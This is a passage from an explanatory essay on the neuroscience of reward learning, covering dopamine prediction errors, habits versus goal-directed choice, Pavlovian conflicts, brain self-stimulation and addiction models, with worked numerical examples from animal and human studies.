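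Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 extended this to time. Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine cells in mice discount future reward at different rates, and Margarida Sousa and colleagues found cells that together map both the size of future rewards and when they will come. Here too, the better option can depend on which cell's discount rate is used. The rat with γ = 0.9 did best by taking one pellet at once instead of two pellets ten steps later. With γ = 0.95, the two later pellets are worth 1.20 pellets now, so waiting is better.

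Combining discount rates doesn't necessarily produce a consistent objective. Suppose a rat averages the values from a patient system with γ = 0.95 and an impatient one with γ = 0.5. It prefers one pellet now, valued at 1, to two pellets in ten steps, valued at 0.60. If both options move ten steps further away, it prefers the two pellets, valued at 0.36, to the one, valued at 0.30. The rat will therefore plan to wait for two pellets, then change its mind when the single pellet is close. Each cell could send the correct teaching signal for its own discount rate, and the rat still wouldn't maximise any single discounted sum of reward.

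### Several signals, several goals

Dopamine cells also differ in what they respond to. In mice navigating a virtual maze, some cells responded to what the mouse saw and others to its movements or the demands of the task, according to The Transmitter. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine responds to threats and not to reward, and other researchers have found action prediction errors there. In songbirds, dopamine reflects errors in the bird's own song.

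Some regions have similar dopamine signals. Qian and colleagues recorded from six sites in the lower part of the striatum and found much the same pattern at each. In Coddington and colleagues' mice, however, dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum began responding to the tone and water only with further training, well after dopamine in the nucleus accumbens did.

Varied dopamine signals could still serve a single goal. Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and colleagues propose that each dopamine cell receives only part of the brain's information, and so signals errors in predicting reward based on that part alone. Together, the cells would still produce a full prediction error for one quantity. This could explain cells that respond to different features of a maze, but it is harder to extend to dopamine signals involved in learning about threats or song.

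When teaching signals concern different quantities, much depends on which synapses each signal reaches. Suppose one region of a rat's brain controls how far it ranges for food and learns only from food, while another controls how often it stops to look for predators and learns only from safety. Ranging one step further gains one unit of food but loses two units of safety, and stopping once more gains one unit of safety but loses two units of food. Each region correctly follows the gradient of its own quantity, so the rat learns to range further and stop more often. Each time it does one more of both, it loses a unit of food and a unit of safety overall.

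This is not an improvement, however food is weighed against safety, as long as both count for something. If both signals reached both regions with equal weight, the rat would learn to range less and stop less, and would be both better fed and safer.

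## Which of the brain's control systems choose by the reward they expect?

Whatever dopamine encodes, a teaching signal only changes what an animal will do later. An animal chooses by expected reward only if it uses a prediction of what its actions will lead to at the time it acts. Psychologists usually divide the control of behaviour among three systems, and only one of them clearly does this.

*Pavlovian* responses need the least learning. The animal learns that a cue predicts food or pain, and the cue then triggers an innate response, such as approaching or freezing. A *habit* is a learned action that a familiar situation triggers without the animal considering what the action will bring. In *goal-directed* choice, the animal considers what an action leads to and how much it wants that outcome now. When the light comes on in the two-lever box, a Pavlovian response might make the rat approach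 the feeder. A habit would make it press the left lever. Goal-directed choice would also make it press left if it is hungry and expects a pellet for doing so.

Drummond and Niv (2024) trace the last two systems to a dispute between the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, while Tolman thought that animals learn which outcome an action produces. Experimenters can test the two views by devaluing the outcome or by breaking the link between pressing and food, because a rat should respond immediately to either change only if Tolman was right.

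### Making the food disgusting

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a devaluation test in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and got another kind for free. The experimenters then made each rat dislike one of the foods by injecting the rat with a drug that made it ill after eating that food. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered food, those that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

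Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now produced something nasty, because no food came. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. A rat that had stored only the number 0.72 for a left press could not have done this, because getting ill away from the lever would not have changed the number.

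In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed less for the spoiled food if they had made 100 rewarded presses beforehand, but not if they had made 500. Researchers usually take this to mean that pressing starts as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with more training.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe two exceptions. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods still adjust to devaluation after long training. Rats also still adjust actions close to the food, such as putting the head into the food tray, although the evidence for this is weaker. Brain damage can impair one kind of control and spare the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still adjust to devaluation after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front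 of the brain, fail to adjust even after moderate training.

Failing the devaluation test does not prove that an action is a habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that a rat might fail because it can't accurately retrieve what it knows about the outcome, or can't act on it. And overtrained rats ignore devaluation only in tests where no food arrives.

An animal could also pass the test without working through the consequences step by step. It might store a prediction of where each action eventually leads, called a *successor representation*, and multiply it by what that outcome is worth now. Suppose a rat has stored an 80 per cent chance that a left press ends in a pellet. If a pellet's worth drops from 1 to −1, the value of pressing drops from 0.8 to −0.8 at once. But if the rat learns, away from the lever, that the click no longer leads to a pellet, the stored 80 per cent stays the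 same until the rat presses again. In two behavioural studies, Momennejad (2017) found signs of this pattern in people, who adjusted more readily to changed rewards than to a changed sequence of events.

A rat that uses either method chooses by expected reward, since it predicts an outcome and considers what that outcome is worth now. It earns the maximum only if its predictions are accurate and it searches far enough ahead. The unlucky rat in the first section planned well from a bad sample and lost half its pellets. A misleading observation can likewise switch a planner to a worse lever in one step, so a planner doesn't necessarily follow the reward gradient. Devaluation can't show whether the rat pursues the food or its own evaluation of the food, because the illness affects both.

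### Habits are hard to produce in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported that people can also be trained into habits. Their participants pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Participants who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not.

Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that they had tried to produce this effect in five experiments, but longer training didn't make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. Two of the experiments were direct attempts to repeat the snack study. Two others used a task in which people acted to avoid something unpleasant, and the fifth rewarded correct responses and later told people which outcomes had lost their value.

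This could mean that people rarely form habits in a laboratory, or that they form them but override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in 2019. People in their study practised one set of responses and then learned a revised set. They made more of the old responses when they had very little time to answer, but with more time they corrected themselves before acting. An ordinary devaluation test gives people enough time to correct themselves, so it may miss a habit.

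### Trusting the more certain estimate

If a brain has two systems that evaluate actions, it needs a way to decide between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. In their model, the goal-directed system searches a tree of possible consequences, and the habit system stores action values learned by temporal-difference learning. Each system also tracks how uncertain its estimates are.

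The tree search makes better use of scarce experience. When a rat finds food in the tray, the tree search can immediately revalue every action that leads there. Temporal-difference learning updates those values one step at a time, over many trials, so the tree search's estimates are more certain early in training. But searching takes a lot of computation, and the model assumes that every step of search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds none.

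Suppose that after long training the stored values have a variance of 0.025, while the planner's estimate has a variance of 0.01 from limited data plus 0.01 for each step it searches. Putting the head into the tray takes one step of search, so the planner's variance is 0.02, below 0.025, and the planner controls the action. Pressing the lever takes two steps, the press and then the tray, so the planner's variance is 0.03 and the stored value controls the action. The rat will then press for food it no longer wants but be reluctant to collect it. With two levers and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which raises the variance of the stored values more than the planner's, so the planner stays in control.

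In simulations, the model reproduced all the main devaluation results. Daw, Niv and Dayan say they sought a single explanation of a largely qualitative pattern, not a close numerical fit. They also had little evidence of how a brain might compare the uncertainties. However, in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) found that disrupting the right side of this region in people shifted control towards the stored values. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with low working memory capacity.

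In this account, both systems estimate expected future reward. A habit based on stored values could therefore follow the reward gradient, and could earn the maximum reward under conditions like those for Q-learning, but it would still not be choosing by expected reward.

### A task with a rare transition

Experimenters can't easily make people ill to devalue a reward, and the method would work only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests planning on every trial. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial, they chose one of two symbols, which led to one of two coloured screens. There they chose between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted throughout the experiment, so people had to keep learning.

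Suppose symbol A leads to the pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to the blue screen otherwise, while symbol B does the reverse. You choose A, happen to land on blue, and win money there. If you repeat whatever choice won money, you will choose A again. If you plan, you will be more inclined to choose B, because it leads to blue more often. When your estimate of the blue screen's value rises by 0.1, the value of B rises by 0.07 and the value of A by only 0.03.

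On average, people used both stored values and planning. They repeated their first choice more often after a win, but the increase was smaller when the win had followed a rare transition. The effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 people, and 10 showed some sign that the type of transition changed it. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weights were 61 per cent for stored values and 39 per cent for planning.

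Brain scans cast doubt on the idea that the two systems are separate. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both stored values and values calculated by planning, although they had expected prediction errors there to use stored values alone. Planned values contributed more in people who planned more. The brain's prediction errors may therefore include forecasts from a model of the task.

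The task also gives people little reason to plan. If the best symbol on one screen wins 60 per cent of the time and the best on the other wins 50, the better first choice raises the chance of winning by only 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* mentions this weakness and analyses data from a newer version in which planning increases reward more. People may adapt to such differences. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that people rely on planning to different degrees depending on the demands of the environment.

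### Planners with the wrong model

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare think that much of the apparent evidence for stored values in this task comes from people who plan but misunderstand the task. Their preprint *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, revised in 2020, shows how this could happen.

Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with mistaken beliefs about the task and found that the standard analysis could misclassify them as a mixture of planners and stored-value learners. For example, a participant might wrongly believe that some first symbols are unlucky and lower the chance of winning on whichever screen follows. If this participant chooses A, lands on blue and wins, they will reasonably conclude that A isn't unlucky and choose it again. They are planning from a model, but they seem to be simply repeating whatever was rewarded.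 Feher da Silva and Hare also found that many real participants had misunderstood the task in important ways.

The researchers then tried to prevent the misunderstandings by giving the task a story that explained the rare transitions. An early account of this work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes one version about magic carpets, with 21 participants, and another about spaceships, with 24. With these more detailed instructions, people's choices showed little or no influence of stored values.

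This is strong evidence against taking the 61 per cent literally, but weaker evidence about how people choose outside the laboratory, where nobody explains the task. Castro Rodrigues (2022) reports an experiment in which people first did a similar task without knowing its structure. Most of them repeated choices that had been rewarded, and only a minority learned from experience to plan. Planning increased sharply once the experimenters explained the structure. People may therefore choose by expected reward mainly when they have a usable model of the task, and may not build one quickly by themselves.

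Two experiments in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* also found evidence of learning from stored values that could not be explained by people planning whole sequences of actions and repeating them as a unit. Participants seemed to do both. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), by Feher da Silva and Hare, shows that the opposite error is also possible, because small changes to the design can make a learner that only stores values look like a planner. The reliability of a two-step result therefore depends on how well the experimenter knows what the participants believed.

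### Habits that store no values

Daw, Niv and Dayan's habits depend on reward because each stored value is an estimate of it. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig propose that habits depend only on repetition. Each time the animal takes an action in a situation, the strength H of that habit moves closer to 1, and the strengths of the alternatives move closer to 0:

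H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1 − H(s, a)]

The equation has no reward term. With α = 0.1, the strength of a habit rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten presses in a row and to 0.88 after twenty, whether or not any pellets arrive. A separate goal-directed system seeks reward and finds the good lever, and the habit system copies what the rat keeps doing. After enough training, the habit can control the behaviour, and spoiling the pellets does not weaken it because it never depended on them.

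The model therefore explains the devaluation results as well as stored values do, but it has different implications for whether habits optimise. Suppose bad luck has made a rat press the worse lever on 60 per cent of trials. Learning from reward would tend to correct this, but learning from repetition strengthens the worse habit. Such a habit follows the reward gradient only when something else has already made the better action more common. It can then keep the rat earning the maximum as long as the task stays the same, but the habit itself does not optimise in any of the four senses.

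### A dopamine signal for repetition

*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal in mice that could train such habits. An *action prediction error* is the difference between the action an animal takes, counted as 1, and how strongly that action was predicted. If a mouse goes left when the prediction for left was 0.5, the error is 0.5. Once the prediction rises to 0.95, going left gives an error of only 0.05.

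The mice started each trial at a central port, where a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones told them which side port would give water. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded to the water. In the tail of the striatum, it responded when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. This movement response shrank as the mice learned, and was smaller when a mouse repeated its last choice for the same sound. It grew again when white noise replaced the familiar sound, even though the movement was the same. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the tail response.

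To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make the choice that had been paired with dopamine. The light did not bias the choice on the same trial, and it had no significant effect when delivered with the outcome instead. The mice also showed no preference for a place where they received it, so this dopamine strengthened actions even though the mice did not seek it.

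In the same study's simulations, a mouse with only the repetition system never learned the task, because it began by choosing at random and then reinforced those random choices. A mouse with only a reward-driven system did learn, and a mouse with both learned faster. In real mice, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice chose correctly on more than about 65 per cent of trials. This fits the idea that the tail of the striatum gradually takes over what a reward-driven system has learned.

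However, dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, as Greenstreet and colleagues confirmed in the same mice. They suggest that different dopamine cells may carry the two signals, but they have not yet separated the signals in this task.

### People who repeat their mistakes

People usually repeat rewarded actions most, so learning from reward is hard to distinguish from learning by repetition. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (Collins, 2025) separates the two by looking at mistakes. Across seven datasets, 594 participants learned which of three keys was correct for each picture in sets of two to six. They could hold the answers for a small set in working memory, but for larger sets they had to rely on a slower process.

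Suppose the correct key for a picture of a cat is key 2, and you have wrongly pressed key 1 three times and key 3 once. A learner that stores values starts every key at 0.33 and, after each press, moves that key's value a tenth of the way towards the reward received. It now has 0.24 for key 1 and 0.30 for key 3, so if it makes another mistake, it is more likely to press key 3. A learner that only counts repetition has 0.51 for key 1 and 0.40 for key 3, so it is more likely to press key 1 again.

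When people had only a few pictures to learn, they avoided the mistakes they had already made. With six pictures, that tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included six. Late in learning, people in two datasets instead favoured the mistake they had made more often. Models that combined working memory with slow learning from stored values could not reproduce this pattern, even when the slow learning ignored negative feedback. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that treated "incorrect" exactly like "correct" and so learned only which key the person had pressed for each picture.

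The slow process can't learn a good policy on its own, and working memory can only when there is little to remember. Together they do well, because working memory produces mostly correct responses and the slow process repeats them. Collins simulated the combination on a task with two options and found that its slow part came to resemble a learner that tracks reward. The combination also fitted best for 34 people in a version where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

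A separate analysis, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, supports the claim about working memory. It used computer-generated programs to describe how people chose among four options that gave between 1 and 100 points. The program that described their choices best completely replaced the old value of the option just chosen, rather than moving it towards the new reward, as a memory of only the last reward would.

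Collins doesn't claim to have ruled out value learning in people. A model with all three processes could also reproduce the mistakes, though it fitted less well overall. In tests given some time after learning, without feedback, people's choices do fit the standard account. People in these experiments also saw each picture only 10 to 15 times, while animals in dopamine experiments often train for hundreds of trials. But the results are another reason not to infer a reward-learning process from how well a model fits choices.

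If Collins is right, the part of the mind that tracks reward in these tasks is also the part that could choose by expected reward. Remembering that key 2 was correct for the cat is a simple prediction of what pressing it will bring. But the experiments never devalued the points, so they can't show whether people's choices depended on how much they wanted the points.

### A cue for salt

Pavlovian responses can also depend on a forecast. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported in 2013, a lever slid out of the wall and then extremely salty water squirted into the rat's mouth, whatever the rat did. A different lever came before sugar water. The rats learned to shrink away from the salt lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that produce a strong need for salt, which these rats had never felt before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and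 nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since receiving the drugs.

A stored value can't explain this, because all the rats' experiences with that lever had been bad. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains such reversals by combining what the animal has learned about a cue with its present bodily state. If the salt lever has a stored value of −1, multiplying that value by any positive measure of need leaves it negative. So the bodily state must either add something to the value or help work out a new one from the knowledge that the lever predicts salt.

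*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits an idea older than the experiment, that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on both learning and bodily state, to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who built on earlier work by Dalbir Bindra. The evaluation of salt itself also appears to reverse. In recordings described in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt normally lowered rats' dopamine activity below its resting level. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced peaks larger than those seen earlier with sugar.

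The rats revalued the cue by what it predicted and what they now needed, which is half of what goal-directed choice requires. But this doesn't show that they chose by expected reward. Approaching the lever had never produced the salt, so they had no good reason to expect more salt from approaching it than from staying away. Actions that do produce salt are a better test of choice, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes evidence that salt-depleted rats will perform such actions even if they have never been depleted before.

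### Chasing food away

Pavlovian approach is usually harmless, because going towards a sign of food tends to bring an animal closer to the food. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key for pigeons and then gave them grain, whether or not they pecked the key. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of the 70 birds pecked it within 160 trials, and most began between the 20th and 40th. Pecking had no effect on whether the grain came, but grain still followed the pecks, so reward could have strengthened them by accident.

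David and Harriet Williams ruled out that possibility in 1969 with an experiment in which grain followed the lit key unless the pigeon pecked it. A peck also turned off the light. Any rule that strengthens actions followed by reward should have eliminated the pecking, but most of the birds kept pecking and losing food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that only one pigeon in the first experiment collected more than 90 per cent of the available grain. In that paper's simulations, birds that cannot stop themselves from pecking lose almost half of the grain.

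Wayne Hershberger set chicks a similar problem in 1986. A food cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far, so the chick could reach it only by walking away. If the cup was one metre away and the chick walked half a metre towards it, the cup retreated one metre and ended up one and a half metres away. If the chick instead walked one metre away, the cup followed for two metres and caught up. The chicks kept chasing the food.

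In 2006 Peter Dayan, Yael Niv, Ben Seymour and Nathaniel Daw explained such behaviour as a competition between Pavlovian and instrumental control (habits and goal-directed choice). The instrumental system learns that not pecking brings food. The Pavlovian system pushes the bird to peck, and the push is stronger the more food the bird expects, regardless of what pecking does.

A simplified version shows how the two can settle into a costly compromise. Let w be the weight of the Pavlovian system, and v the share of lit-key trials that end in grain. Holding back earns one portion and pecking earns none, so the instrumental preference for holding back is (1 − w) × 1, and the Pavlovian push to peck is wv. The two balance when

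v = (1 − w) / w

With w = 0.6, a bird that expects grain every time feels a push of 0.6 to peck against a preference of 0.4 for holding back, so it pecks. Pecking cancels the grain, so the bird comes to expect less and the push weakens. The two balance when its expectation, v, falls to 0.67, where the bird loses a third of its food. A bird with w = 0.52 keeps 92 per cent of its food and a bird with w = 0.65 keeps 54 per cent, so fairly small differences in weight could separate the successful pigeon from the others.

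People show a milder version of the conflict. *Action versus valence in decision making* reviews experiments in which people learn poorly when they have to hold still to win money or act to avoid losing it, which goes against the built-in tendency to act for reward and hold back from punishment. The researchers found no sign in their own experiments that separate brain areas handle the two kinds of control, so the competition in the model need not correspond to one between brain regions.

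Dayan and colleagues regard the inherited Pavlovian tendency as useful, because a young animal doesn't have to discover that food is worth approaching. An animal guided by it can get the maximum reward when the built-in response is also the one that earns the most. In the pigeons' task, the bird's learning doesn't even follow the gradient towards more reward. With each portion of grain, the bird correctly learns that the light predicts food, which makes it more likely to peck and so lowers the reward it can expect. Its forecast of reward may be perfectly accurate, but the Pavlovian system doesn't use that forecast to compare pecking with holding back.

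## Do animals and people pursue the reward signal itself?

The pigeons that lost their grain by pecking were responding to a sign of food. To test whether an animal pursues its own reward signal, experimenters have to offer the signal without the food, as the imaginary third lever did for the rat in the first section. They have been building such levers since the 1950s. Many animals work hard to press them, and some give up food or accept pain to do so. But a signal that strengthens whatever an animal has just done could keep it pressing even if it wasn't seeking anything.

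### Levers wired to the brain

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on a brief current. Some rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour. They got nothing else for pressing, and soon stopped when the experimenters turned the current off.

In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and J. Lindy made rats choose between food and brain stimulation. The rats could press a lever for food during only one hour a day, which was enough to live on. The experimenters then added a second lever that delivered brain stimulation during the same hour. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on that lever that they ate too little to survive. Rats with electrodes in the septal area generally kept eating.

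Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses a similar choice to define a "reward optimizer", an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In Turner's example, the agent would rather get the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. The starving rats come close to meeting this definition, but their food lever gave them food together with its usual reward signal, so they were choosing a strong signal over food plus a weaker one. A strict test would need food that produced no reward signal in the rat's brain.

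An electric current also excites every kind of cell near the electrode, so these experiments can't identify the signal the rats were working for. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path for the evaluation and pursuit of brain stimulation reward* (2020) argues that animals can value and pursue stimulation by a route that bypasses dopamine neurons.

### Mice that accept shocks for dopamine

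Optogenetics lets experimenters stimulate only dopamine cells. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, found that mice readily learned to press a lever for this stimulation. The mice adjusted how fast they pressed when the number of presses required per stimulation changed. Animals pressing for food slow down as they get full, but these mice did not slow down.

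Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested what mice would endure for stimulation of the ventral tegmental area, the main source of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Each reward was 15 seconds of laser pulses. All the mice learned to press a lever for it, and they eventually used up their daily limit of 80 rewards within an hour. A month after their last session, they still pressed the lever when it produced only the flashing light that had accompanied the laser.

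Pascoli and colleagues then paired every third reward with a foot shock strong enough to stop mice pressing for sugar altogether. Over four sessions, some mice cut their self-stimulation by more than 80 per cent and others by less than 20 per cent, with only one mouse in between. Before the shocks, the two groups had pressed equally often and worked about equally hard when the number of presses required per reward kept rising. They also showed no difference in sensitivity to pain in a separate test.

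When other mice pressed for cocaine instead of the laser, 5 of 22 persisted through the shocks. In a later experiment with the laser, 60 per cent persisted, according to Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018). *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* also found that some mice persisted and others did not.

Modest differences between animals could produce a sharp split like this. Suppose each laser reward strengthens pressing by 1 unit and each shock weakens it by s units. With a shock on every third reward, the average effect per reward is 1 − s/3. A mouse with s = 2.5 gains 0.17 units and keeps pressing, while a mouse with s = 3.5 loses 0.17 and gradually stops.

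The mice did differ in one connection, from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum. Pascoli (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, reports that this connection had strengthened in the mice that persisted. Strengthening it in mice that had given up made them press compulsively, and weakening it in the persistent mice had the opposite effect.

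This might mean that the persistent mice valued the stimulation more, or that they had less control over a habit. Lüscher describes the disagreement in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*. The laser experiments suggest that the cortex gains influence over behaviour as pressing becomes compulsive, but other studies of addiction, in people and animals, suggest that the cortex loses control and habits take over.

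### A false lesson or something sought?

On the usual account, dopamine carries the prediction error, so the laser adds an artificial positive error just after the press. An actor-critic learner would then press more without forecasting anything. If the artificial error were large enough, it would also outweigh a shock. So the shock experiments measure how strongly the stimulation drives pressing, but they don't show whether the mouse is seeking the stimulation.

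Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*. Rats first learned that one sound came with sugar pellets and another with laser stimulation of their dopamine cells. Separately, they learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. In the test, the researchers played the sounds with both levers present, but pressing the levers delivered neither pellets nor stimulation.

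The rats had never pressed a lever during either sound, so the laser couldn't have strengthened pressing in response to the sound. If the sound paired with the laser still makes a rat choose the lever paired with the laser, the rat must have learned that both lead to the same thing.

Whether this happened depended on the pulse frequency. Six rats received one second of stimulation at 20 pulses a second, which is close to a natural prediction error. They pressed when every press brought stimulation. When a reward took an average of five and then ten presses, they largely stopped pressing for the laser but kept working for pellets. The laser sound didn't make them press either lever more. The other five rats received 50 pulses a second, a common setting in self-stimulation experiments. They worked about as hard for the laser as for food, and the laser sound made them choose the laser lever.

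As in Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment, the weaker stimulation still caused rats to learn about a redundant sound that came before food. When the researchers then made that food nauseating, the rats responded less to the sound, which shows they had learned which food it predicted. The stimulation produced this learning even though it was not much of a reward itself.

Both trains produced about the same number of spikes in the dopamine cells, but the faster train produced more of them at the start and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Millard and colleagues conclude that strong stimulation creates an artificial sensory event, which the rat seeks as it would a particular food. They think we can learn little about natural prediction errors from experiments that use strong stimulation.

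The groups were small, although a second set of rats confirmed the result for the weaker stimulation. Frequency also can't be the whole explanation, because Pascoli and colleagues' mice endured shocks for stimulation at 20 pulses a second. However, those mice received 150 pulses for at most three presses, while Millard and colleagues' rats received 20 pulses for about ten presses, so the rats' reward might have been too small for the effort.

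The result with strong stimulation is still the best evidence here that an animal can seek something very like its own reward signal. But it doesn't show that the rats chose the laser because they valued it at the time. Peter Holland reported in 2004 that a sound paired with food can prompt rats to press a lever for that food even after the food has become nauseating. The sound may therefore remind a rat of the food, and of the lever that delivers it, without making the rat want the food.

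### Wanting without liking

An animal can seek stimulation without enjoying it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting*, the pull of a reward or its cue on behaviour, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting the reward. Rats can't report pleasure, so Berridge measures liking by their facial expressions. They lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do.

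Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum. The rats no longer ate on their own and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still made the normal facial expressions when sugar water reached their tongues. So losing dopamine removed wanting but seemed to spare liking.

Animals can also want a reward more without liking it more. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into rats' nucleus accumbens. When a cue for sugar appeared, the rats pressed harder than usual for sugar that never came, but they showed no more signs of liking sugar itself. They had received no new sugar that could have taught them to value it more, so the drug must have strengthened the effect of what they had already learned.

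Sensory cues that accompany self-stimulation affect how hard animals work for it. *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* compared rats whose laser stimulation came with a sensory cue with rats that received the stimulation alone. The rats with the cue made many more nose pokes while the laser was already on, even though these pokes had no effect.

If Berridge is right, pursuing the reward signal is different from pursuing pleasure. A rat could press a lever thousands of times for dopamine without enjoying it, and a person could be seeking pleasure rather than dopamine.

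### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Addictive drugs are the nearest thing to a third lever outside the laboratory, since they raise dopamine more directly than food does. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model in which a drug adds an amount D to the prediction error and learning can never cancel it:

δ = max[r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

A fully predicted pellet gives no error, so learning stops. In Redish's formula, the error from a drug never falls below a fixed amount, D, however high the expectation has become. If a drug worth 1 only added D = 0.5 to each error, learning would stop when the value of taking it reached 1.5. With the minimum and a learning rate of 0.1, each dose adds at least 0.05 to that value, so a hundred doses add at least 5. The learner comes to take the drug despite almost any penalty, although it gets no more from the drug than it did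 at first.

This learner isn't aiming at dopamine. It chooses by stored values, as a temporal-difference learner normally does, and the drug has corrupted those values.

Blocking is evidence against the strict version of the model. If every dose produces a positive error, rats should always learn about a cue added before an expected dose. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that the expected dose blocked learning about the added cue, as happens with food. Expectation may also affect the response to laser stimulation. Millard and colleagues cite evidence that error mechanisms regulate the dopamine released by high-frequency stimulation, as they do for other rewards.

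Later models therefore let the errors settle. In *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Palod, Baths and colleagues (2025) try to explain why people with addictions often respond strongly to drug choices while rating the drug itself rather low. In their model, the brain stores values at several levels, from abstract plans down to single movements, and each level learns from the one above. A drug adds a bias each time a value passes down a level.

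Suppose that at the top level food has a value of 10 and the drug only 5, because the drug's value there includes the harm that follows. If D is 3, the drug's value rises to 8 at the next level down and 11 at the lowest, while food stays at 10. The person therefore prefers food when making plans, but their movements are biased towards the drug. In Palod and colleagues' simulations, discounting the future more steeply increased drug-seeking at every level.

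The model describes a possible mechanism, and Palod and colleagues tested it only in simulated choices. But if it is even roughly right, a person can compulsively take a drug that they neither enjoy much nor think is worth taking. Addiction alone would then be poor evidence that people have reward as their goal.

### Which movements a pulse of dopamine strengthens

In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023) studied what a reward signal teaches when there is no lever, cue or food. Mice wandered freely in an open box while a wireless motion sensor tracked each one, and software sorted their spontaneous behaviour into about 35 kinds of movement. The researchers chose one of these as the target. Whenever a mouse made that movement, a laser stimulated its dopamine cells for 0.6 seconds, which released dopamine in a pattern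 similar to the one sugar produces.

The target movement became more frequent after only 10 to 15 pulses, as did similar movements, while very different movements became rarer. Over three days, the similar movements became less frequent and the target came to dominate. Tang and colleagues suggest that similar movements use overlapping groups of cells in the striatum, so dopamine that strengthens one also strengthens the others.

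The pulse strengthened behaviour that tended to occur during the stimulation or in the 1.2 seconds before it, but not behaviour that tended to come afterwards. A three-factor learning rule with a short-lived chemical trace at the synapse would produce this pattern.

The researchers then made the pulse depend on two movements in order, with any amount of other behaviour in between. Fourteen of 15 mice learned this, but those that had naturally left long gaps between the two movements learned more slowly. These mice initially focused on the second movement, which came just before the pulse. They focused on the first movement only once it had begun to occur within a few seconds of the pulse.

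A dopamine pulse reinforces whatever was recently active, including much that didn't cause the pulse, and repetition gradually singles out what did. When Tang and colleagues made a different movement trigger the laser, the mice switched to that movement and the old one returned to its original frequency. A mouse might repeat a turn of the head because it expects something good to follow, or simply because the turn has become more likely, and the experiment doesn't show which. In either case, what the mouse came to do depended on what it had been doing when the dopamine arrived.

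### How a learner comes to want something

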